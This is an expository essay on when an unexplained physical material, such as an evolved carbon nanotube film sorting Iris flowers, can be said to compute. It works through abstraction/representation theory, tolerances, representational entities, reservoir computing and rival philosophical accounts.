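# When a physical system can be said to compute without a model of its physics

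## What is being claimed when an unexplained material is called a computer

Physical computing is the use of a physical object to answer an abstract question, such as what two numbers add up to or which category an item belongs in. The engineers who design an ordinary computer chip can explain why one pattern of input voltages leads to a particular pattern of output voltages. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a small field called evolution in materio have instead used materials that nobody designed as circuits. They attach electrodes to a piece of material, then use an evolutionary search on an ordinary computer to find electrical signals under which the material gives the right answers.

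Julian Miller and Keith Downing proposed the method in 2002, inspired by a circuit Adrian Thompson had evolved on a chip, which turned out to depend on that particular chip's physical quirks. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe using an evolutionary algorithm to program bulk matter, and their candidates include liquid crystal and charge density waves in crystals. *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023) applied the method to a simulated sheet of shallow water, with a real one planned.

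The search is attractive because it exploits a material's properties "without requiring a detailed understanding of such properties", as Mohid, Miller and colleagues (2016) write in *Evolution-in-materio*. This is hard to dispute as a claim about finding the signals, since the search works from scores alone. But it doesn't follow that one can call the result a computer without understanding those properties in detail, and that further claim needs an argument.

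### A film that sorts flowers

Mohid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution-In-Materio* (2015), describes the apparatus in full. Mark Massey and Michael Petty of Durham University made the material by mixing carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon about a nanometre across, into an insulating polymer and dissolving the mixture in a solvent. For one sample, they put a drop of about 20 microlitres on a glass slide that carried two rows of gold electrodes. Heating it at about 85 °C for half an hour drove off the solvent and left a film with 1 per cent nanotubes by weight. The film was a random mix of conducting and insulating regions, because nobody chose where the nanotubes would lie.

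Twelve of the electrodes connect the film to Mecobo, a PC-controlled circuit board that applies and measures voltages. One of the problems Mohid set was to sort the 150 flowers in the Iris data, a standard machine learning exercise, into three species using four measurements of each flower. Four electrodes receive voltages that represent the measurements, and three are outputs, one for each species. The remaining five receive configuration signals, which do not depend on the measurements and act as the device's controls. In one series of experiments, these signals were all constant voltages.

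The search starts from a list of numbers that sets the configuration voltages and each electrode's role. Mecobo applies those voltages, along with the four for the first flower, for 32 milliseconds. Meanwhile it samples each output electrode 25,000 times a second, which gives at most 800 readings per electrode, and the software averages them. The PC uses the three averages to assign a species. After all 75 flowers in the training half of the data have been tested this way, the PC scores the list on how well its answers matched the known species. It then makes four randomly altered copies of the list, tests each on the film in the same way, and keeps the best of the five, choosing a copy over the original if they tie.

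In this series Mohid stopped each run after 50 rounds. That comes to about 200 configurations and 15,000 presentations of a flower, or about eight minutes of applied voltage, excluding overheads. The best-scoring configuration was then tested on the other 75 flowers, which had not been used in the search.

The accuracy of such devices varies widely. Mohid reports that Clegg and colleagues, using similar films and different electronics, classified about 69 per cent of the training flowers correctly on average over ten runs, compared with a third for guessing. On a set of banknotes with two classes, another film reached about 95 per cent over five runs. Both figures are for the data on which the search had trained the device, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on other data.

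No step in this loop is specific to nanotubes. The same software would run and produce scores if a slice of potato were between the electrodes instead.

### The process and the function

In the flower experiment, the word "computing" tends to blur the distinction between a physical process and a mathematical function. In the physical process, charge moves through a film and voltages settle at certain places. The function assigns one of three species to every set of four measurements. Someone has to connect the voltages with the flowers and their species, because the film contains neither.

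The encoding is the rule that turns an abstract input into a physical setting of the device. Here it converts a petal length in centimetres to a voltage between −5 and 5 volts. The decoding is the rule that turns a physical reading into an abstract output. The readout is the part of the apparatus that takes the reading and applies the decoding. In Mohid's case, it consists of a sampling circuit and software that averages and compares.

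A decoding can be very simple. In *Evolution of Electronic Circuits using Carbon Nanotube Composites*, Massey, Kotsialos and colleagues trained a mixture of nanotubes and liquid crystal to sort pairs of voltages into two classes, and measured the response at two points. If the first reading is no higher than the second, the answer is class 1; otherwise it is class 2. The error is the fraction of cases this rule gets wrong. It began at about one half, the error rate of random guessing, and fell to 0.16 at best during training.

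Even a simple rule for reading a material's output can determine which function it is said to compute. Suppose a film has two inputs, each either on or off, and its output is 0.1 volts with neither on, 0.5 with one on and 0.9 with both. If outputs above 0.3 volts count as "true", the film is an OR gate. If the threshold is 0.7 volts instead, the same film, with the same currents in it, is an AND gate. If only outputs between the two thresholds count as "true", it is an XOR gate, which is true when exactly one input is on. Mohid describes similar experiments in which Kotsialos and colleagues used one threshold for AND, a lower one for OR, and a pair of thresholds for XOR.

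It makes no sense to ask what function a film computes until someone has stated the encoding and the decoding. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) go further. Their abstraction/representation theory holds that without an encoding and a decoding step, a physical system only undergoes physical changes and does not compute. Philosophers who reject that view still have to say which function they mean. If they place no limits on the choice of encoding and decoding, they face triviality arguments, which conclude that nearly every physical system computes nearly every function.

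### What anyone knows about the film

People who say that nobody knows how an evolved device works can mean quite different degrees of ignorance.

A film that has just come off the hotplate is one extreme. Its makers know the recipe but can't predict the voltage at any electrode under any given setting, which here counts as knowing nothing about the device.

If Mohid tests the best configuration on 75 new flowers and counts the correct answers, the result is a phenomenological theory, meaning a tested summary of which inputs give which outputs, with no account of why. Horsman, Stepney and Kendon, in *When does an unconventional substrate compute?*, grant that such a theory can predict, but they think it takes much more work to convince anyone that the theory accounts for all the relevant changes.

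The summary describes one film, under one set of configuration voltages, over the range of inputs that someone tried. It also holds only if the output depends on the present input alone. Mohid cites a warning from Miller and his co-authors that a material may retain some memory of earlier signals unless it can be reset. If it does, its score partly reflects what happened before the test. Massey and colleagues class the nanotube and polymer films as static, because the applied fields barely disturb their structure. Nanotubes in liquid crystal, by contrast, move and form new pathways during training, so a table of inputs and outputs from the first hour may not describe the device in the third.

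A physical theory of the device is an account of its internal processes from which one can derive its outputs. Researchers know that some nanotubes conduct like metals and others like semiconductors, that the current through these films rises steadily with voltage, and that a higher concentration of nanotubes probably opens more metallic paths. But they can't use this general knowledge to predict the reading at the third output electrode when the input is data for a particular flower. Massey and colleagues say they had no analytical model of the electrical properties of their liquid crystal mixture, and they chose a search method that didn't need one.

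A physical theory doesn't guarantee that a system computes what is claimed, because the theory can be wrong. For example, soap films between pegs don't always form the shortest network joining the pegs, although the theory that a film settles into its state of least energy predicts that they will. Horsman and colleagues point out that real films can get stuck in a state that has less energy than nearby states but not the least possible, and then the network is too long. A physical theory therefore needs testing as much as a table of results does, but it also gives a reason to expect a particular result at settings nobody has tried.

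### Computing, knowing and relying

"This film is a computer" can mean that the film, with its encoding and decoding, computes a certain function, that we know it does, or that we may rely on it as we rely on a calculator. People easily confuse these claims, and much of the disagreement about unconventional devices seems to come from this confusion.

Suppose one of Mohid's configurations of the flower sorter would have given the right species for every iris in the world, but nobody had tested it on the second batch of 75 flowers. Running that batch would have changed what people knew, but it is hard to see how it could have changed what the film was doing with the first batch. On this view, whether a device computes is separate from the evidence that it does.

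For Horsman and colleagues, whether an unconventional device computes depends on how confident one is that the physical process and the abstract function will agree: "Without this confidence, it is not computing." They define computing as using a physical system to predict an abstract result, and someone with no grounds for trusting the answer isn't predicting anything. Such a person is experimenting on the device or still engineering it.

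That is a fair description of the user, but an awkward condition to place on the device. Fletcher (2018), in *Computers in Abstraction/Representation Theory*, asks what would objectively settle whether the required confidence is present, especially since the theory allows non-human users that may have nothing one could call confidence. Two laboratories could also use the same film, encoding and decoding but have different test records, so that only one had the required confidence. If confidence were part of computing, the film would compute when that laboratory used it and stop when the other took over. It seems better to treat confidence as a requirement for knowing that the film computes and for relying on it, and to leave open for now whether computing itself requires it.

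If a film classifies 69 per cent of flowers correctly in test after test, its owner knows its accuracy quite precisely but would be foolish to rely on it for anything important. A film that classifies 95 per cent of banknotes correctly might do for a first pass if a clerk checks the rejects, but would be useless as the only safeguard. How reliable a film must be depends on the consequences of a mistake, which can't be learned by measuring the film. Whether the first film is computing the flower classification badly or computing some other function well depends on the error tolerance agreed beforehand.

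### What depends on the answer

The most immediate practical question is whether to trust answers that nobody has checked. This question arises even for a logic gate with two binary inputs, where one can test all four combinations. Horsman and colleagues observe that any later use of a theory differs from its tests at least in time, and a gate that passed its tests may later drift. The flower sorter may drift too, and its possible inputs far outnumber the flowers in any test. Someone who already knows a flower's species doesn't need the film, so the device is useful only for unchecked cases.

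Size is also a limitation. Mohid chose data sets with few measurements and few classes because a 12- or 16-electrode array had no room for more. Digital engineers build larger machines by joining small parts whose behaviour they understand, using rules for how the parts combine. Nobody has such rules for the film. A larger film is a new piece of material, and without a physical theory, Horsman and colleagues would require its owner to test it from scratch. Even a second film of the same size may need separate training, as Miller and Downing expected for devices of this kind.

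It is also unclear how much of the computing the film does. Much of the flower experiment takes place in the PC, which scales the inputs, runs the search, averages the readings and picks the species. The film contributes only what remains, which might be little on an easy problem. Massey and colleagues say that a single threshold on one of the two inputs would solve their task completely. They did not give the readout access to the inputs, so the material had at least to carry the distinction between species through to the electrodes. Whether that counts as computing is open to question. Fletcher quotes a reply that Horsman and colleagues later gave to the suggestion that a rock might compute. They argued that all the work of matching the rock's states to the right answers is done in setting up the representation, and that the rock has computed none of it. A sceptic could say the same of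 the film.

To judge a particular device, one first specifies the function, the encoding, the decoding and the permitted error, so that the claim could turn out false. One then identifies who or what does the encoding and decoding. Because some encoding can always make the answers correct, one has to decide which encodings to accept and measure how much of the computation the material does under them. One then tests the device under conditions that were not used in the search, and decides whether those tests can replace the missing theory.

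## Writing the claim down so that it can be tested

To claim that a film adds numbers is to claim that a process in the film corresponds to addition. Abstraction/representation (AR) theory expresses this claim as a square diagram, with the device along the bottom edge and the mathematics along the top. The diagram also includes the encoding, the decoding and the permitted error.

### Two routes to one answer

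The bottom edge represents a device's change from one physical state to another. For Mohid's flower sorter, the starting state is the film with certain voltages on its electrodes, and the end state is the same film some milliseconds later. The top edge represents a rule that turns one abstract object into another. The rule might be a physicist's equation or a computer program, and the objects might be numbers, strings of bits or even words, though Horsman and colleagues point out that physics limited to words like "heavy" and "light" won't be very precise.

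The representation relation leads from the bottom edge to the top, taking a physical state to the abstract object that describes it, as when an engineer counts a high voltage as a 1. Horsman (2015), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, stresses that this is not a mathematical function, since a function takes mathematical objects as inputs and this relation starts from a physical thing. It is easy to confuse a physical state with its description, but "0.74 volts" only describes one feature of a film's state, and its accuracy depends on the voltmeter. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Horsman and colleagues recount that a cable connected in an unexpected way had produced a wrong arrival time, so the fault lay in the step from the detector to its description.

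Instantiation goes from an abstract object to a physical state that it describes. This is harder than describing a physical object, which is always possible, because some descriptions have no physical instance. Horsman's examples include unicorns and Turing machines with infinite tapes. AR theory therefore treats instantiation as a derived step. It is shorthand for using a tested theory of the device to find a physical state that fits the description, whether by calculation, simulation or trial and error.

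There are now two ways to get from the starting state to a description of the result. One can describe the starting state and apply the abstract rule, or one can let the device run and describe where it ends up. The square commutes if the two descriptions agree. Fletcher writes the condition, in slightly different notation, as

d( C(R(**p**)), R(H(**p**)) ) < ε

where **p** is the starting state, H(**p**) is the state the device reaches, R is the representation relation, C is the abstract rule and d is the distance between two descriptions. In words, the theory's prediction for the represented start state must lie within ε of the represented end state. In Fletcher's version the theory supplies C as well as R, because it matches the physical process to an abstract rule just as it matches physical states to abstract objects. So a claim that a film computes XOR covers every starting state in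 some range, and one good match supports it only a little.

### Choosing the tolerance

Few real devices would pass if the two descriptions had to match exactly. Ladyman and colleagues used a similar diagram that requires an exact match. Horsman and colleagues think this is stricter than experimental practice, and they let the tolerance depend on the purpose. A student measuring a well-studied circuit for an assignment can accept a looser match than a team looking for the Higgs boson.

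*When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) gives the current wording, in which a square "ε-commutes" if the distance is at most ε. The 2014 paper and Fletcher require a distance of less than ε. This small change lets us set ε to zero to require exact agreement, which is the natural standard for a logic gate.

Some of the mismatch can arise even when nothing is broken. By the time a thermostat responds to a room's temperature, the room has already warmed or cooled a little, so the response fits a slightly out-of-date temperature. The 2026 paper allows such errors if they are small enough for the heating to stay under control.

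One also has to choose what the distance measures. If the flower sorter's answers are compared flower by flower, a single wrong species makes the claim false. Alternatively, one could treat all 75 answers as a single abstract object and let the distance be the fraction that are wrong. A film that gets 69 per cent right is then at a distance of 0.31 from the true classification, so the claim that it sorts irises is true at ε = 0.35 and false at ε = 0.1. Sensibly, ε should be smaller than the fraction of flowers that guessing gets wrong, which is about two-thirds. At ε = 0.7, any material would pass if the software always named the same species.

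### When the two routes disagree

A mismatch doesn't show which part of the square is wrong. In science, researchers start with a physical system and look for a rule that describes it, so if the gap exceeds ε they change the rule. For example, a physicist whose equation predicts the wrong output voltage for a film will rewrite the equation. In engineering, researchers start with the rule and look for a device that follows it, so they change the device. Someone evolving the film into an XOR gate keeps XOR and changes the configuration voltages.

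Horsman and colleagues now describe both science and building a computer as debugging. Scientists debug the abstract model, while people building a computer debug the physical system, including how they put data into it and how they represent its output. People working with an evolved film may be tempted to start by changing how they represent the output, because moving a threshold is much easier than making new material.

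Researchers can also change both the model and the device. *Co-designing the computational model and the computing substrate* (Stepney, 2019) proposes adapting the model to the material while re-engineering the material to suit the model. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (Kalita, Butler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a device that sends photons through beam splitters and derives a programming language from what the device can do. These are reasonable ways to develop a computer, but they make a test result harder to interpret. If both the rule and the device can change after a mismatch, no mismatch counts against the claim until someone holds them constant.

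Computing starts once the square closes reliably. The user begins with an abstract problem, instantiates it in the device, lets the device run, and represents the final state as an abstract answer. AR theory calls this the compute cycle. It starts and ends on the top edge but follows the bottom edge in between, so the user never works out the top edge. Physicists do the reverse when they use a theory to predict what a system will do. They start from a physical system and work along the top edge without running the system.

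### Four requirements and a sum

In the 2014 paper, Horsman and colleagues list what a physical system needs before anyone can use it as a computer:

1. a theory of the device that people have tested in relevant situations and are confident about;
2. a representation relation and an instantiation relation, for getting answers out and data in;
3. at least one basic physical operation that takes input states to output states;
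4. commuting squares for the theory, the representation and the operations together.

These are necessary conditions. The 2026 paper says that identifying components that establish ε-commuting squares is enough to demonstrate computation, but instantiation in that paper still rests on many rounds of scientific testing, so its standard is less permissive than it sounds. Horsman calls the theory valid if the squares have commuted in every case tested, and good if one can also be confident about untested cases. How to justify that confidence when nobody knows the physics is a separate question.

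The standard example, used in both the 2014 and the 2026 papers, is a digital computer adding 01 and 10, the binary forms of 1 and 2. The instantiation sets voltages in two parts of the hardware that serve as registers, with a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. The circuitry then changes the voltages. The user represents the final voltages as bits by the same rule and gets 11, binary for 3. Along the top edge, a sequence of abstract gate operations also turns 01 and 10 into 11, so the square commutes. Someone who didn't know the sum would skip the gate operations and rely on the voltages.

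That square covers only one sum. Two 2-bit numbers can form 16 ordered pairs, so to call the device an adder is to claim that all 16 squares commute, including the one for 11 + 11 = 110, which needs a third output bit. Engineers can be confident about sums they have never run because each gate has its own tested square and a further theory covers how gates combine, as Horsman and colleagues set out. If an unconventional device's squares commute only to within ε, the error from one operation may carry into the next, and anyone who chains operations has to allow for this.

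The literature uses the word "encoding" in two ways. In the 2014 paper, encoding is the step from the abstract to the physical, such as from the bit 1 to a high voltage. A separate step, "embedding", puts the user's problem into a form the machine can accept. For instance, six friends splitting a £50 restaurant bill embed their problem as the division 50/6, then encode it by pressing buttons on a phone. For Fletcher, and in the 2026 paper on control systems, encoding is the abstract step from the problem to a description of the machine, and instantiation is the step from that description to the physical device. For evolved materials, it is simplest to use "encoding" for the whole process of getting from the problem to the device, such as from a petal length to a voltage, and "embedding" for any purely abstract part of it.

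### An invented XOR gate

An invented example shows how to fill in the square for a film that nobody understands. Suppose a search has found configuration voltages for a film with two input electrodes and one output electrode. The encoding puts 0 volts on an input electrode for a 0 and 1 volt for a 1. The decoding counts an output above 0.5 volts as 1 and anything else as 0. The claim is that the film computes XOR, with ε set to zero. The readings are made up:

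| Input | Voltages on the input electrodes | Output reading | Decoded output | XOR of the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 V, 0 V | 0.21 V | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 V, 1 V | 0.74 V | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 V, 0 V | 0.69 V | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 V, 1 V | 0.25 V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the input 01, the top left corner of the square is the abstract pair of bits, 0 and 1. The bottom left corner is the film with 0 volts on one input electrode, 1 volt on the other and the configuration voltages switched on. The bottom edge is the movement of charge through the film until the output electrode settles, and the bottom right corner is the settled state. The voltmeter and the threshold convert that state to a 1 in the top right corner. XOR, the top edge, also maps 0 and 1 to 1. The difference between the two results is zero, so the square commutes, as it does for the other three inputs.

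AR theory allows the decoding to differ from the reverse of the encoding, as it does here. Horsman and colleagues describe a kind of nuclear magnetic resonance computing in which the inputs are phases and delays of radio pulses and the output is the intensity of a spectrum. But a claim about what a system computes has to state the chosen encoding and decoding. Kalita and colleagues say that a system performs an abstract computation "given the representation", so this film computes XOR given 0 and 1 volt at the inputs and a threshold of 0.5 volts at the output.

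One can fill in the corners of the square without knowing why the input 01 produces 0.74 volts. But the square still relies on theory in two places, and one is much better supported than the other. Putting 1 volt on an electrode relies on the theory of power supplies, which nobody seriously doubts. The bottom edge relies on the claim that this film, at these configuration voltages, responds to its inputs as XOR would, and the only evidence for that is the table. This difference in support is easy to see in Fletcher's version, because one has to encode the function as well as its input.

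The claim also needs a domain that specifies which inputs it covers, at what temperature, and for how long. Otherwise, if the film gives 0.55 volts for the input 11 tomorrow and so fails to compute XOR, its owner could reply that the claim was only about today. Stepney (2024), in *Physical reservoir computing*, asks for a well-characterised square "over a known domain", and rejects devices whose promoters keep only the results that happen to match.

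The threshold also hides a good deal of variation. The reading for the input 10 could fall by anything less than 0.19 volts without changing the answer. If the claim were about the voltages themselves, with 0.2 volts expected for a 0 and 0.7 for a 1, the readings would differ from the expected values by 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05 volts. At a tolerance of 0.05 volts, the film would then pass under the 2026 wording but fail under the 2014 wording, because the difference for the input 11 equals the tolerance.

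*Autonomous Physical Computation* (Dehghani, 2026) allows for variation by grouping physical states instead of using ε. Many physical states can share one abstract label, but the square must commute exactly over a stated set of states. This requires that physical states with the same label always lead to states that also share a label. For example, if 0.9 volts and 1 volt both count as an input of 1, replacing one with the other must never push the film's output across the threshold. One can't check this from the four readings, because each comes from a single pair of input voltages. Dehghani also requires the groups to stay distinct under noise. The gap between 0.25 and 0.69 volts is encouraging, but one would have to repeat the measurements to check that they do.

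An earlier formulation, the main definition in *Physical Computing* (Dehghani and Caterina, 2023), is too strict for a gate like this. It requires that converting a physical state to its abstract description and back return the same physical state. Readings of 0.74 and 0.69 volts both become 1, and the voltage cannot be recovered from the 1. Dehghani and Caterina suggested relaxing the requirement, and grouping many physical states under one label is a natural way to do so.

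### The nanotube film as a reservoir

Stepney applies AR theory to a real device, a film of carbon nanotubes and polymer used for reservoir computing. In this method, one drives a fixed, complicated system with a stream of inputs and trains only a simple readout of its responses. The model that Stepney uses is the Echo State Network, a network of simulated nodes with random connections. At each time step t it follows two equations:

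x(t + 1) = f( ρW x(t) + Wᵤ u(t) )

v(t + 1) = Wᵥ x(t)

Here u is the input, x is the list of the nodes' states and v is the output. W and Wᵤ are grids of random numbers. W sets how strongly the nodes affect one another, and Wᵤ sets how strongly the input affects them. ρ scales the influence of the previous state, and f is a function that flattens out for large values. The new state depends on the old one, so earlier inputs still affect the network, but their effect fades. Training changes only Wᵥ, which sets how much each node contributes to the output.

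In a physical reservoir, a piece of material replaces the first equation. In Stepney's account, instantiation covers making the film, configuring it for a task and feeding in the data. The film then evolves under the laws of physics, and the bottom edge of the square represents this evolution.

Representation begins with the voltages on another set of electrodes, which a PC combines using the trained weights. In an invented example, three electrodes read 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 volts and the weights are 2, 1 and −3, so the output is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2. The PC repeats this arithmetic on every run, so Stepney includes it when counting the resources the computation uses. The weights don't fit neatly into the square, because they act on the output but also help to determine which function the device computes. Stepney lists them among the inputs in the 2024 tutorial.

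It is less obvious what belongs on the top edge. Nobody wired the film as an Echo State Network with a particular W, and according to the tutorial, the material doesn't have to resemble the network's internal structure. So one can't compare the film with a network node by node, but one can compare its output with the correct output for the task. The abstract rule is then the task itself, such as predicting the next value in a series. If the right value in the invented case were 1.25, the gap would be 0.05.

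Stepney and co-workers have also compared the film with the model more generally, using a method called CHARC. They try many configurations of a simulated network and the material, and measure general properties of each, such as memory capacity. The range of properties the material can reach indicates how many different reservoirs it can be. The nanotube film could act only as relatively small reservoirs compared with a simulated network of 100 nodes. CHARC helps in choosing a material, but it doesn't replace a square for the particular task, since a film with a wide range of behaviours could still get that task wrong.

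For a trained reservoir, Stepney takes the error on independent test data as a measure of ε. This is the error the device achieved, and one still has to decide, preferably beforehand, how much error to allow. The kind of average also matters. Training minimises the mean square error, which can be small even when an important answer is wrong. A film that gives 99 exact answers and misses the hundredth by 1 has a mean square error of only 0.01.

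The claim should also specify how long the device will run. Stepney cites a case from Jaeger and colleagues in which a good prediction diverged after many thousands of time steps. That is typically many times longer than researchers train or test a reservoir.

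## Identifying who or what does the encoding and decoding

Horsman and colleagues hold that a physical system computes only if someone or something encodes its inputs and decodes its outputs. In AR theory, they call whatever does this the representational entity or, in the 2014 paper, the "computational entity".

This account requires identifying who or what does the encoding and decoding because the laws of physics don't separate computers from everything else. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states just as lawfully as a calculator does. The difference, on this account, is that somebody puts a question into the calculator and gets an answer out. So the same object could go through the same changes twice and compute only one of those times.

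### The student, the cat and the inscription

The simplest case is a student working out a problem on a calculator. An observer can find out, by watching closely, whether the student is putting information into the calculator and taking it out again. The observer might get this wrong, but there is a fact about whether the student is doing so.

Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and by chance types a program for solving a differential equation. A programmer could have made the same keystrokes. Horsman and colleagues say the cat isn't calculating anything, because cats can't encode and decode differential equations. So whether a candidate passes the test depends on what it can represent as well as on what it did.

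Their next example comes from communication, which they treat as a computation whose output is the same as its input. Nobody could read hieroglyphic inscriptions between the loss of the ancient Egyptian language and the deciphering of the Rosetta Stone. During that time the inscriptions were only potentially communicating, just as a computer is only potentially computing if its user disappears before reading the result.

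It follows that if a circuit board logs a film's output voltages on Monday and someone decodes them on Friday, whether the film computed on Monday depends on what someone did on Friday. This is odd but not absurd, since whether a goal was the winning goal also depends on the rest of the match. But it makes computing a fact about how people used the film as well as what the film was doing at the time.

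A person can also take part in a computation without being its user. Scientists have built online games in which the players' moves help to sequence the genes of ash trees or to optimise circuits for quantum computers. The players don't know how the scientists encoded the problem, so the scientists are the representational entities and the players are part of the computer. The same was true of the people once employed as "computers", who worked in groups doing small repetitive sums. An artificial intelligence could also run such a game, and it would then be the user, with the human players as components.

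### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Horsman and colleagues argue that computing can need a user without depending on anybody's opinion or intentions. Their theory requires only that encoding and decoding take place, and whether they do is, they say, an objective fact. They compare this to the honeybee's "waggle dance". Whether the dance carries information is also an objective fact, even though scientists debated it at length before accepting in the 1960s that it does.

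Fletcher objects that nobody has given a general test for a representational entity. The student is an easy case because we already assume that students mean something by pressing keys. Encoding and decoding are abstract steps, so it is unclear what an observer should look for in a slime mould or a circuit board. Horsman and co-workers suggest one sign. If a process could carry out the same abstract operation in several physical ways, the abstract operation is what matters. Fletcher asks for whom it matters, and which kinds of variation count. A stream could reach the sea by many routes, but this doesn't suggest that it represents anything.

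His other objection is that a system might represent itself. If a physical system with enough possible states is its own representational entity, then for any function, some encoding will match the system's starting state to the input and its final state to the correct output. Unless the theory limits what can be a representational entity, almost any sufficiently complex object could be computing almost anything.

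Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, distinguish open from closed systems by whether the representational entity, which does the encoding and decoding, is part of the system. A laptop is open because the person who does the representing is separate from it. So is a slime mould that people use to find the shortest path through a maze. A closed system includes its own representational entity, so a system that represents something only because a human observer says so isn't closed. To show that a rock is closed, one would have to show that it actively uses representation in its own processes, which they consider highly implausible.

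AR theory is surely right that rocks don't compute. But Fletcher points out that the theory doesn't define "active" or "explicit" representation, or explain why only that kind should count. The verdict on rocks therefore comes from common sense rather than from the theory.

### Fletcher's repair and its price

Fletcher proposes Agential AR theory, in which only agents can be representational entities. To be an agent, something must meet three conditions:

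1. It has access to the abstract objects involved, or understands them, at least in principle. These include the encoding, the decoding and the representation.
2. It can observe or measure the outcome of the physical process and compare it with the abstract prediction.
3. It can, in principle, gain evidence about whether the theory of the device is valid.

Humans meet these conditions but rocks don't, so a rock can't be its own user. Fletcher leaves the cases in between to cognitive science, where he expects researchers to reach agreement over time. The conditions also exclude encodings too complicated for any agent to grasp. Computing occurs only when an agent with the right abilities actually encodes the problem and measures the result.

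Most people who type on a laptop don't know how a keystroke becomes a voltage. Fletcher still counts them as users, because the laptop's designers do know and belong to the same community. Someone who found an alien machine could not rely on its designers in this way, so they would have to develop a theory of how it behaves in enough circumstances before computing with it.

One drawback, which Fletcher acknowledges, is that bacteria and DNA probably no longer count as computing for themselves. Another is that whether a system computes depends on which community of agents is considered, since he allows that there could be several communities with different abilities. If cognitive science never settles where agency begins, he would restrict agents to humans. That would make the theory easy to apply, but it would exclude by stipulation the artificial users that the 2014 paper allows.

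### Bacteria and steam engines

Some bacteria use chemical signals to steer towards food. Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017) argue in *Abstraction and representation in living organisms* that bacteria can represent information in arbitrary signal molecules and use it to improve their food supply. A signal molecule is arbitrary if a different one could have carried the same signal. In that case, chemistry alone doesn't determine what the molecule means, much as a high voltage could stand for either 0 or 1.

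In *The representational entity in physical computing*, Stepney and Kendon (2021) use a bacterium to show that the entity that encodes and decodes needn't be a human brain. They also add this entity to the theory's square diagram, making it a cube. One face represents the computer, and the opposite face represents its user, who goes from having a problem to having a solution.

A bacterium can't tell anyone that it is using representation, so researchers have to decide whether that describes it well. Horsman and colleagues admitted in 2018 that the claim that bacteria use representation is controversial. In Fletcher's view, we are the representational entities, and we find it useful to describe bacteria in computational language that they can't understand. The disagreement is about whether a user of a signal only has to respond to it usefully or must also be able to grasp what it stands for,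 and more observations of bacteria may not settle it.

Control systems raise a similar problem in machines. A control system consists of a plant, which is the thing being regulated, and a controller, which keeps the plant close to a desired state. In their 2026 paper, Horsman and colleagues conclude that every controller computes and that the plant is its user. They work through five examples:

| Control system | Plant (the user) | Controller (the computer) | What the controller sends back |
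|---|---|---|---|
| Digital thermostat | Heater | Digital circuit | A voltage |
| Older thermostat | Heater | Coil of two metals that bends with temperature | On or off |
| Centrifugal governor | Steam engine | Spinning balls linked to a collar | A valve position |
| Car heater with a manual knob | Heater | The driver | A turn of the knob |
| Memory check in the Apollo Guidance Computer | Main processor | Parity checker, which looks for corrupted data | Carry on or reset |

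In each case the controller works out how far the plant is from the desired state. The governor does this without electricity. When the engine slows, the balls drop and move the collar, which opens the steam valve. The collar's height stands for the engine's speed, and the difference between that height and a preset one determines how far the valve moves.

The driver is another human who is part of the computer. If the driver turns the knob for a passenger's comfort, the driver is the controller and the passenger is the representational entity. If the driver turns it for their own comfort, they are both.

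The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that regulates something without computing, to argue that the brain might not compute either. The 2026 paper rejects the example and holds that the controller computes. It concedes, however, that the engine and governor as a whole are not a computer, because they produce a regulated flow of steam and not the answer to an abstract question.

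Calling a steam engine a user sounds strange, and the paper adds that the engine is only a proxy for the engineer who designed the system. The proxy matters because, according to the 2014 paper, computing stops if the user leaves before decoding the result, yet a governor can run long after its designer has died. If the engine stands in for the designer, something is always there to receive the output.

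But it is then hard to say what else could be a stand-in. A natural pond spills more water the further the water rises above its lip, which brings the level back down. The physics resembles a controller's, but no engineer set the level, so presumably the pond isn't computing. If someone dug an identical pond to hold the water at that height, the 2026 argument seems to imply that part of it would be computing. This is consistent with AR theory, which doesn't require physics alone to determine whether a system computes. But the objective fact the theory relies on here is about the pond's history.

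### Computing without a user

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini denies that computation requires representation. On his mechanistic account, as Fletcher quotes it, a physical computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent vehicles" according to a rule. A vehicle is a physical variable, such as a voltage, defined only by how it can vary and not by what it is made of. If a calculator finishes a sum after its owner has walked away for good, it has computed on this account but not in AR theory. The account still refers to purpose, because a mechanism's function is what it is for, and this also limits which mappings from physical to computational states are acceptable.

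Others think that even this makes computation too much a part of the physical world. Alexander Lerchner calls the mistake of treating a computational description as if it were an intrinsic physical process the "abstraction fallacy". Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend the charge and extend it to the mechanistic account. They mainly argue that running a program can't make a machine conscious, but readers can assess their claims about computation separately.

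They argue that whoever describes a mechanism as computing has already chosen which physical differences count as different states, where the mechanism ends, and how its states map onto a computation. The physical facts don't fix these choices. Bishop and Nasuto add that two unlike mechanisms that perform the same computation share an abstract type, and that it takes a "mapmaker" to identify which systems belong to that type.

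The last step is weak. "Wing" is an abstract type that covers structures as different as those of bats and beetles, but bats could fly before anyone classified their wings. The point about choosing states is better, since the same film can serve as an OR gate or an AND gate depending on the threshold, and nothing in the film determines which threshold to use.

But if an engineer connects the film to a readout switch that trips at the threshold for AND, that threshold becomes a physical fact about the larger device. The charge therefore counts heavily against calling the film alone an AND gate, and less heavily against calling the film and switch together one. It still has some force there, because if "on" meant false for the inputs and the output, the same device would be an OR gate. AR theory largely agrees with Bishop and Nasuto that computing isn't intrinsic to matter, but differs in treating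 the mapmaker as another physical thing whose presence one can check.

### Who uses an evolved film

During the search for a flower sorter, the PC does the encoding and decoding. AR theory allows one computer to use another object as a computer, so the PC could be the representational entity. But it mostly follows rules that Mohid wrote, so it seems closer to the heater in a thermostat system, a proxy for the person who designed the system.

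Mohid left the search to choose where the flower's measurements enter the film, so no person picked that part of the encoding. But anyone can read it off the winning configuration afterwards, which should be enough for Fletcher.

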